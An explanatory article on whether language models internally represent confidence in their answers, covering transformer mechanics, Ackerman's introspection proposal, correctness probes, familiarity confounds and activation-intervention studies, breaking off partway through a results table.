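# How language models might read their own confidence: later layers, earlier representations, and training to answer or abstain

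## What is the proposed mechanism, and does a transformer's design allow it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Companies train these models further to answer questions, and want them to abstain when an answer would probably be wrong, either by saying "I don't know" or by choosing an opt-out option. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong.

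Random refusals are unlikely to explain those numbers. If o4-mini had refused half of its questions at random, its share of right answers would have fallen to about 12%. The newer model refused half and still scored 22%, so either it had learned far more facts than o4-mini or it mostly refused questions it would have missed.

A language model could identify the questions it should decline in several ways. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical SimpleQA item: "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" A model could go by the wording alone, since models tend to get questions about minor awards in particular years wrong. It could also use general knowledge of what language models get wrong. An outsider who sees only the question could use either method just as well. But the network may also contain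 a signal that differs depending on whether its search for the name found something, and a later part of the network might use that signal. Christopher Ackerman, a researcher who tests language models for introspection, has sketched how training could produce this mechanism.

### From question to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and that each vector has 5,376 numbers. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, and the numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

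A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel: the stream computes nothing itself, but each layer can pick up what any earlier layer put there. For a single token the update is

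r(l+1) = r(l) + f(r(l))

where r(l) is the token's vector after layer l, and f is whatever layer l+1 computes. Repeated over the whole stack, this makes the final vector equal to the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added. A layer's contribution stays in the stream until a later layer adds something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that.

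Each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time, and attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head reads from one token's residual stream and writes to another's. The formula omits this; for attention, f also takes the vectors of earlier tokens as input. In models that generate text, a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. A head often handles just 64 or 128 numbers, a small part of the stream, but a signal as simple as "sure" versus "unsure" needs only one.

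After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The network first learns to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes three common stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and good responses. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes whole answers and a rule-based checker gives each one a pass-or-fail reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reasoning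 version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was post-trained on about 2.3 million worked examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

Some training methods target abstention directly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers took passages from the pre-training data, prompted Llama 3 to write a factual question about each, and sampled several of its answers. Llama 3 also judged the answers. When they were consistently informative but wrong, it generated a refusal, and the developers trained it on that refusal. *TruthRL* trains the same behaviour with a reward that favours correct answers, penalises false ones and accepts "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. Both methods act on outputs without specifying what should happen inside the network, which Ackerman's proposal does specify.

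### Measuring confidence, and looking for it inside

Researchers measure a model's confidence from its outputs in two ways. Log-probability confidence is the probability that the output distribution assigns to the chosen answer. Verbal confidence is what the model states when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Either measure can be good or bad in two largely unrelated respects.

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving fuller bins more weight. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks answers, as the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A score of 0.5 is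 no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers five questions, and its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The table gives three sets of confidence values for these answers, with the ECE computed from two bins, below and above 0.5.

| Confidence in the five answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
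| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six right-wrong pairs. The top row orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every value ruins the calibration but doesn't change the order. Giving 0.6 for every answer matches the overall accuracy exactly but doesn't help the model decide which questions to decline. Order matters most for abstention, because a model whose confidence is well ordered but too high or too low overall can compensate by moving its threshold. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B rated its own answers to trivia questions. Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, which is reasonable calibration and a moderate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

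Researchers use three techniques to look for confidence inside the network. A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier trained to read a quantity, such as whether the answer will be correct, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Activation steering tests whether the network uses it. Researchers add a chosen vector v to the residual stream at layer l during a forward pass, replacing r(l) with r(l) + αv, and watch how behaviour changes. The vector might be the average activation on high-confidence questions minus the average on low-confidence ones, and α sets the strength. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another to find out which ones carry a given piece of information.

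### Ackerman's four claims

Ackerman offered his short proposal as conjecture in a forum reply, hedging it with "I can imagine" and "maybe". The proposal contains four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

1. Post-training in which a model evaluates its own outputs leads it to form representations of confidence in the late-middle layers. The size or the sparsity of the residual stream vectors might carry them.
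2. Late layers learn to map these representations to a decision either to answer or to admit ignorance. Ackerman thought this especially likely because developers probably train for that decision by reinforcement learning.
3. The same training may push the choice of response down into early layers. The final layers would then have more room for other work, such as predicting what the model itself would say.
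4. Attention may learn to extract signals about the model's own state from earlier in the context.

The size of a vector, meaning its length or norm, depends heavily on layer depth in practice, so a test of size as a confidence signal has to compare questions within one layer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured the norm in a 46-layer Gemma model and found that it rose from roughly 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last.

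A further difficulty is that a layer in Gemma 3 has no access to the original length of its input vector. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the layers normalise their input with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its typical size. Length can still matter indirectly, because a component of fixed size shrinks after the division when the rest of the vector has grown. It can also matter at the end of the stack. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons in the final MLP which regulate a model's expressed confidence by changing the scale of the normalisation.

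Elhage and colleagues noticed that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, which is a problem for using sparsity, the share of entries at or near zero, as a confidence signal. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged but change which entries are near zero. Sparsity is therefore meaningful only relative to a particular set of axes, such as the individual neurons of an MLP. Neither difficulty rules out the broader claim. A confidence signal could just as well be a direction in the stream, along which the activation has a large component when the model is likely to be right. Researchers use probes and steering vectors to look for signals of this kind.

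### The feed-forward objection

A reader asked Ackerman whether transformers, as purely feed-forward networks, could introspect at all. He replied that he had expected they could not, until games in which a model may answer or pass gave some positive results. Chamba makes the objection more fully on the forum LessWrong, arguing that a language model cannot return to a previous layer. Once the model has produced a token, Chamba says, that choice is fixed, the whole model runs again for the next token, and the intermediate states that serve as its working memory are lost.

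The proposed mechanism only needs information to move from earlier layers to later ones, which a transformer's design allows. A confidence signal would form in the late-middle layers, and late layers would act on it. Within one pass, layer 20 cannot use what layer 50 computed for the same token, but the mechanism doesn't require that.

The part about lost working memory is mistaken, as an example with Gemma 3 27B shows. The model has 62 layers, and the prompt is the question about the Rosenblatt Award followed by "Answer:". Suppose that after layer 40, chosen only for illustration, the vector at the colon contains a component that is high when the network has retrieved a name and low when it has not. Layers 41 to 62 all receive this component at the colon unless one of them cancels it. Any of them could respond to a low value by adding a vector that raises the logit of "I", the start of "I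 don't know", and lowers the logits of names.

Now suppose the signal was middling, the model gave the name "Sugeno" a probability of 0.3, and the software picked it. "Sugeno" enters at the bottom of the stack as the next token. When it reaches layer 41, attention can look back at the colon and read the colon's vector as it stood after layer 40, confidence component included. Layers 1 to 40 at the new token cannot do this, because the colon's vectors that they can read come from before the component formed. The same rule gives the reach of every state at the colon:

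| State at the colon | What can read it at the colon | What can read it at later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 20 | Layers 21 to 62 | Layers 21 to 62 |
| After layer 40 | Layers 41 to 62 | Layers 41 to 62 |
| After layer 61 | Layer 62 | Layer 62 |
| After layer 62 | The unembedding matrix | Nothing, except through the emitted token |

The objection has some force in the bottom row. The last layer's output reaches later tokens only through the token it helped to select, and "Sugeno" is the same token whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.95. The loss is modest, though, because layer 62 at the new token can still read the colon's state after layer 61, one update before the state that set the probabilities. The number of layers left to act on the signal is a tighter limit. If the signal is complete at layer 40, 22 layers remain to turn it into a decision, compared with one if it is complete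 at layer 61. The proposal is therefore more plausible if confidence appears in the late-middle layers than if it appears only at the top.

Running the model again for each token does not prevent it from using its earlier activations. The activations at the colon depend only on the text up to the colon, so running the model again on the same text recreates them. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this in their experiments when they paste a model's earlier answer into a new prompt. The internal representation just after the answer is the same as if the model had just written it. In practice, software stores what attention needs instead of recomputing it, but attention at later tokens would have access to the same states even if the program discarded and recomputed everything for each token.

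Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) state in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information inside a transformer can move up to a higher layer or right to a later token, and that only emitted tokens carry it from later layers back to earlier ones. They also calculate an upper bound on how many successive operations a model can perform before it has to emit a token. For Gemma 3 27B at its maximum input length, the bound is 11,662 elementary steps. This limits long silent reasoning but hardly limits reading a confidence signal. By the same way of counting, a weighted sum over all 5,376 numbers in a vector takes about 14 steps, one for the multiplications and 13 for adding the products in pairs.

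Some transformer designs limit these routes somewhat. According to the Gemma 3 technical report, five of every six layers use local attention, which covers only a window of recent tokens, so only ten of the 62 layers can attend to the whole context. A short question and its answer fit inside the window, so the example still holds, but a signal from far back in a long conversation has fewer routes to the current token.

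A transformer's design allows later layers to read confidence from earlier representations, as Ackerman describes. This result is weak because the same argument shows that later layers could read anything an earlier layer computes, including much that no later layer ever uses. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models use a confidence signal. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, an essay on LessWrong, gives reasons to expect little such use. It argues that in the first phase of training a model predicts text that others wrote, and an accurate view of its own activations would hardly help. Training on human preferences then rewards knowledge of what users like. The essay grants that a sense of its own uncertainty could help a model answer truthfully, but argues that assessing its own uncertainty doesn't require anything as robust as introspection.

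### What would count as introspection

That last point depends on the definition of introspection, and Ackerman's is demanding. He defines it as the ability to internally form and use a representation in which a self-referring subject truthfully bears some attitude to one of its own cognitive states. "I know where the dish is" has the right structure: a subject ("I"), an attitude (knowing), and a state with its own content (where the dish is). "Many people would say yes" does not qualify, because it is not about the speaker.

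The definition requires the representation to cause, result from or be made up of the state it describes, which rules out a plausible story that happens to be correct. The system must also build the representation on the spot, not recall a stored sentence about itself. "Use" in the definition means more than talking about the state, and Ackerman prefers tests in which a model must act on it, for instance by passing on a question it would get wrong. He at first assumed that introspection must happen without any output, which in a transformer means within one forward pass. After a reader objected that this excluded too much, he leaned towards dropping the requirement and testing models both with and without written reasoning.

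Ackerman's own mechanism could exist and still fall short of this. Suppose a direction in the residual stream tracks whether an answer will be correct, and late layers turn a low value into "I don't know". The first two claims would be true of that model, but it would be much less clear that anything in it represents a subject with an attitude, since the direction might only represent how hard the question is. Ackerman gives a functional answer: no neuron has to stand for "I believe that X", as long as some pattern of activity works as though it did and nothing else would explain the behaviour. However, abstention can often be explained without such a pattern.

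Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a different test in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model's reports fail this test if a classifier that uses less computation and sees only the question predicts the model's confidence as well as the model does. A weaker notion is enough for much of the evidence on abstention. In this weaker sense, a model has introspective access if it uses information about an internal state that comes from the state itself, rather than from inference based on the input or general knowledge. This definition requires neither a subject that refers to itself nor a comparison with outsiders, and researchers can test for such access by changing the state while keeping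 the question the same.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Even if late layers read a confidence signal, that signal could be either of two different things. Psychologists have drawn this distinction for people. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) considers someone who judges whether a pattern of dots is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The person receives a noisy internal sample, X_act, and answers "right" if it is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct, given the information the person has.

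In a first-order model, the same sample determines both the choice and the confidence. Suppose a sample from a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation 1 has the value 0.2. The person answers "right", and by Bayes' rule the probability of being correct is 0.60. With two options, this probability can never fall below 0.5, because any evidence that favoured "left" would have changed the answer, so a purely first-order system cannot conclude that it has just made a mistake.

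Evidence that arrives after the choice removes this restriction. If a second sample of −1.0 arrives and the person combines it with the first, the probability that "right" was correct drops to 0.17. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model. In their second-order model, confidence depends on a separate sample, X_conf, which is correlated with but not identical to X_act, the sample that drives the choice. The person uses X_conf and the choice itself to infer what probably led to the choice, which is the same computation as judging somebody else's answer. When the two samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one.

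Kumaran and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. On a second-order account, the network separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question, using information that the probabilities do not contain. Ackerman's proposal is compatible with both. His late layers could be reading the same activations that determine the output probabilities, in which case the "representation of confidence" would just be the strength of the leading answer. Or they could be reading the result of a separate check. A transformer could perform such a check before it answers, in the layers between retrieving a name and emitting it. It has more computation available for one afterwards, when later tokens can attend to both the answer and the states that preceded it.

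These accounts are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. People's confidence typically rises with the strength of the evidence when they are right and falls with it when they are wrong. Fleming and Daw show that all three of their models produce this pattern, so it does not by itself show self-monitoring. Error detection is more informative, because the simplest first-order account cannot explain a language model that chooses between two options and then rates its choice as probably wrong. But the postdecisional model would also predict this.

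## What inside a model tracks whether it knows the answer?

First-order and second-order accounts of confidence both require something inside the network to differ between questions the model will get right and questions it will get wrong. Researchers have looked for this difference since at least *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic studied its own models of up to 52 billion parameters.

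### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration, and listing the model's other attempts at the same question helped the model spot wrong short answers. But P(True) is measured after the model answers, so it can't show whether the model has a signal of what it knows before then.

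P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's predicted probability of answering a question correctly, based on the question alone. To produce this prediction, the researchers added an extra output to the network, which reads the last token of the question. They trained this output together with the rest of the network on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushes the prediction towards 0.67.

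On new trivia questions, P(IK) in the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86. The same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and 0.61 on Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word. P(IK) also depended on the rest of the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, but rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, so the predictor had learned more than a list of hard trivia topics.

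However, a model can answer correctly without knowing the answer. If asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, it would be right about three times in four by picking at random. A bigger limitation is that the researchers retrained the whole network, so the training may have created the signal. Probes avoid this problem because they don't change the network's weights.

### How to train a correctness probe

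Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each question through a model and saved the residual stream vector at the question's last token, before the model had written anything. Then they let the model answer and graded the answer. The average vector for questions it got right is μ_true, the average for questions it got wrong is μ_false, and the probe's direction is w = μ_true − μ_false. A new question with vector h gets the score

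score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and |w| is the length of w.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with μ_true = (4, 3) and μ_false = (1, −1). Then w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with h = (3, 2) scores (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.1. The score is positive, so the question falls on the side of those the model tends to get right. The researchers measured only AUROC, so they didn't need to choose a threshold.

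Other studies fit a logistic regression, which learns the weights and a bias from the labelled examples. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) does this for the options of multiple-choice questions, training on 90% of the questions and testing on the rest.

The layer has to be chosen on separate data, because picking the one that scores best on the test questions would inflate the result. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose it. In every model, the AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle, and the best layer usually lay between the midpoint and the end. This roughly fits Ackerman's guess of the late-middle layers, and it leaves later layers that could act on the signal. Training the probe on about 160 questions gave robust results, and training it on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of more than 48,000.

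### Do probes work on other subjects?

A probe that works on new questions from its training dataset may still have learned a quirk of that dataset, for instance that its opera questions are hard. A stronger test is to train on one dataset and test on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on notable people's birth years, the countries of cities, Olympic medals, simple sums and GSM8K. They compared the probe with a text-only classifier, which used a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model instead of the tested model's activations. They also asked each model to state its confidence before answering. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

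| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text-only classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA in five of the six models. An AUROC of 0.8 on familiar material is therefore weak evidence that a model has any special information about itself, since a classifier trained on the model's past results can do as well from the wording alone. The probe did better on new subjects, beating the classifier in all six models on people, cities and sums, and in five on medals. The activations contain information that carries over from trivia to birth years and that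 a general summary of the text lacks.

None of the methods transferred well to GSM8K. Probes trained directly on maths do much better, which suggests that the activations do contain information about success in maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 0.84 over three maths datasets, including GSM8K, against 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the problem. The margin was smaller on programming problems, where the best probe scored 0.91 and the word-based classifier scored up to 0.86.

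Different subjects seem to need different directions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles, with some exceptions, such as those for people and cities. Directions from the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, transferred between the most pairs of datasets. The evidence better supports a fairly general direction for factual questions, at least in larger models, than a single direction for every kind of question.

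Long reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, taking the majority answer of five attempts. From low to high effort, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One likely reason is that with more reasoning, the outcome depends more on steps the model hasn't taken yet. A non-linear probe recovered an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, which suggests some of the information was still there in a form a linear probe misses. But the non-linear probe did far worse than the linear one at predicting the success rate on contest problems, so the evidence for this non-linear explanation is weak.

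### Correctness or question difficulty?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers can use any difference between the two groups, most obviously the difficulty of the questions. If some questions are hard for every model, a signal for general difficulty would predict errors even if it contained no information specific to this model.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects more than a question's general difficulty. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pre-training data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. If P(IK) measured only difficulty shared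 by both models, it couldn't be higher for each model on its own questions. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to the model, though the gap is small, at about six percentage points.

To compare difficulty for humans with difficulty for models, Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from American school competitions, each with a difficulty score based on how students had done. Probes predicted this human score with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. But in GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human scores did. The activations therefore seem to hold information about both human and model difficulty, and human difficulty is easier to read from them.

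Even difficulty for one particular model is a property of the question. A model that samples its answers may get the same question right once and wrong the next time, and comparing those attempts holds the difficulty fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in Ouro, a model that runs its layers several times in a loop. It tests a probe that reads Ouro's hidden states partway through its written response against a classifier that has only the text. In one version of the analysis, the probe beat the text classifier by 0.131 over all questions. Between attempts at the same question, the probe scored 0.655 and the classifier 0.611, with a confidence interval for the difference of −0.035 to 0.124. Most of the probe's clear advantage therefore came from telling questions apart, and it may have had no advantage at telling right attempts from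 wrong ones.

A second probe in that study was trained to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, its prediction matched the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. Ouro's hidden states apparently contained a good deal of information about the right answer even when the model answered wrongly. A second-order check could use that information, but finding it with a probe doesn't show that Ouro performs such a check.

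### Familiarity and recall

Fame is another rival explanation, besides difficulty. In Mistral 7B, the birth-year questions with the highest scores on the trivia direction included those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which the model answered correctly, but also one about A. A. Milne, which it got wrong by ten years. The lowest-scoring questions included ones about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith, which it answered correctly. These examples are hand-picked extremes, but they look more like a ranking by fame than by correctness.

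In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, regardless of whether its answer is true. For example, a model that has learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago can use it to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. If the model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may guess that she was born in Portland without recalling anything about her.

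To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B about 12,000 factual sentences to complete. For each wrong answer they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. When the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, like Obama's birth in Chicago. They called the remaining errors unassociated. Then they trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC values for LLaMA-3-8B:

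| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone detect unassociated errors almost as well as the model's internal states do, so most of a probe's success on them could come from how well known the subject is. Associated errors are much harder to detect, and neither page views nor the model's output probability detects them better than guessing.

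This is also why a probe's overall score can be high even when it does much worse on one kind of error. AUROC over a mixed set of errors is the average of the scores for each kind, weighted by how common each is. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, so a probe that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the others would get 0.89 overall. Only about 1% of wrong answers on the least popular subjects were associated errors, compared with 29% on the most popular, where a wrong answer is also more likely to sound right.

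Cheang and colleagues slightly overstate their case in concluding that the states reflect recall and not truth. The definition of an associated error already selects answers that depend heavily on the subject, so we should expect attention to look similar for these errors and for correct answers. The figure of 0.69 is also well above 0.5, and the last token's hidden state has some information about truth that the output probability lacks, although the figure for Mistral was only 0.63. Both models are also small by current standards.

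A recall signal could still support much of Ackerman's proposal. The component imagined earlier for the Rosenblatt Award question is one example, since it tracked whether the network had retrieved a name. If late layers used such a signal, the model would decline questions about obscure awards and people, but it could still say, wrongly, that Obama was born in Chicago.

### A direction, a size, or something else

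Nearly all of this evidence concerns directions, because linear probes detect directions. They are poorly suited to finding a signal in a vector's length or sparsity. The vectors v and −v have the same length and zeros in the same places, but a linear probe without a bias gives them opposite scores.

Ackerman suggested that the size or sparsity of residual stream vectors might carry confidence, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. His behavioural experiments in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) use output token probabilities as a stand-in for the internal signal. He reasons that the network can't read those probabilities while it is still computing them, but may have access to an earlier signal that correlates with them. The probabilities are a rough stand-in, since their AUROC for correct answers ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 across models.

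Cheang and colleagues come closest to testing vector size. They measured the average length of the vectors at the subject's name in each layer of LLaMA-3-8B. The vectors were shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers in nearly every layer, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. For associated errors, they were about as long as for correct answers. Vector length therefore tracked whether the model had learned much about the subject, but, like popularity, it didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers. The researchers link this to earlier findings that names that appear more often in training produce longer vectors.

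This is weak support for Ackerman's version. He meant the late-middle layers, but the largest difference appeared in the first half of a 32-layer network, at the subject's name, some way before the answer. A 5% difference between averages also doesn't show how well length would sort individual questions. Sparsity lacks even this indirect evidence.

Size could also matter at the end of the network, where the final-MLP neurons that Kumaran and colleagues mention act on the last normalisation. Suppose one of these neurons adds a component in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The component has no direct effect on any logit, but it makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else. If the length doubles, every logit halves. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three possible tokens give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 changes the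 probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Such a neuron can lower a model's confidence without changing its top choice. This is useful for calibration but a poor fit for Ackerman's mechanism, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't move "I don't know" above a name that was ahead of it. There is also no later layer to use the change. These neurons might apply a confidence signal that the network computed earlier, but abstention would need a component that raises some logits relative to others.

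### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe's success depends on the activations and the labels researchers provide, not on what later layers do. Suppose a later layer reads the stream through a matrix W, and W multiplied by the probe's direction w gives zero. Then the size of the component along w doesn't affect what the layer computes, but the probe works just as well. If the same holds for every later layer and for the unembedding matrix, the signal has no effect on the output even though the probe can read it.

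Less extreme cases are probably more common. A probe might read a mixture of familiarity, topic and question length, while the network's decision to abstain uses only familiarity. The probe's scores would then correlate with abstention even though the network uses a different direction.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a correlation of this sort. Some of their models answered "I don't know" despite being pressed to answer, and those questions scored even lower on the trivia direction than the questions the models got wrong. This is suggestive because it links the probe to something the models did without training for the task. But the researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the probe, which may have tilted the direction towards abstention. An unfamiliar name could also lower the score and trigger the "I don't know" through separate mechanisms.

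More powerful classifiers make this problem worse. In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the activations, attention outputs and MLP outputs of all layers of Llama-2-7B. On TriviaQA it correctly classified 77% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 60% for an earlier classifier that used only the final hidden state. The network is clearly better at detecting errors, but its accuracy is harder to interpret as evidence about Llama-2-7B, because it may combine information from distant layers in ways that no part of Llama does. A single neuron in a later layer could, by contrast, read a simple direction.

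One way to measure the gap is to compare a probe with the model's own report on the same runs. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes this comparison in the open model OLMo 3 32B. The researchers inject a representation of one of nine sentences at the bottom of the network, train a probe to identify it from the activations at layer 24, and have the model pick a number from 1 to 9. When the probe succeeds and the model fails, the information has reached layer 24 but the model hasn't used it to answer. The same design would work for confidence, with a probe for correctness instead of sentences.

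Even when a network uses a signal, it may not be monitoring itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares this with judging whether a film review is positive, which requires a model to use its hidden states but which nobody calls introspection. The paper also describes a rule that reports tampering whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable and causally connected to the state without representing that state as the system's own. The paper uses a strong notion of introspection, which a model need not meet to decline questions sensibly. Its later layers only have to respond to the signal, which researchers can check by steering along the probe's direction.

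## When is confidence computed, and how do later tokens read it?

A model that answers a question and then states 85% confidence could have produced that number in two ways. It might compute its confidence only when asked, from the question and the answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result in its activations at that point, and retrieve it by attention when asked for a rating. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues call these the just-in-time account and the cached retrieval account. Only the cached retrieval account fits Ackerman's suggestion that attention extracts signals about the model's own state from earlier in the context.

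### The newline and the final colon

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. Gemma first answered each question in a few words, getting 77% right. The researchers then pasted the question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a newline, instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" without any reasoning, and the text "Confidence:". Each class begins with a different token, so the first token after the colon determines the rating.

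The newline right after the answer is the most important position for distinguishing the two accounts. The activations there can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If they contain an evaluation that drives the rating, the network made that evaluation before the request. The network produces the rating at the final colon. As a control, the researchers repeated their interventions on the token just after the newline.

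The prompt weakens the test a little because it opens by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. The experiments can therefore show that the model evaluates its answer before the request, but it is less certain that it does so in ordinary writing, where nothing presents the answer as finished.

### Four ways of changing the stored state

The researchers intervened on one position and one layer at a time. The table shows where each kind of intervention had its largest effect in Gemma's 62 layers.

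| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Layers 21–25 | Layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | Near-complete recovery, rising after layer 30 | No recovery |
| Noising | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption, rising after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swapping | Peak at layer 26 | Later layers | No effect |

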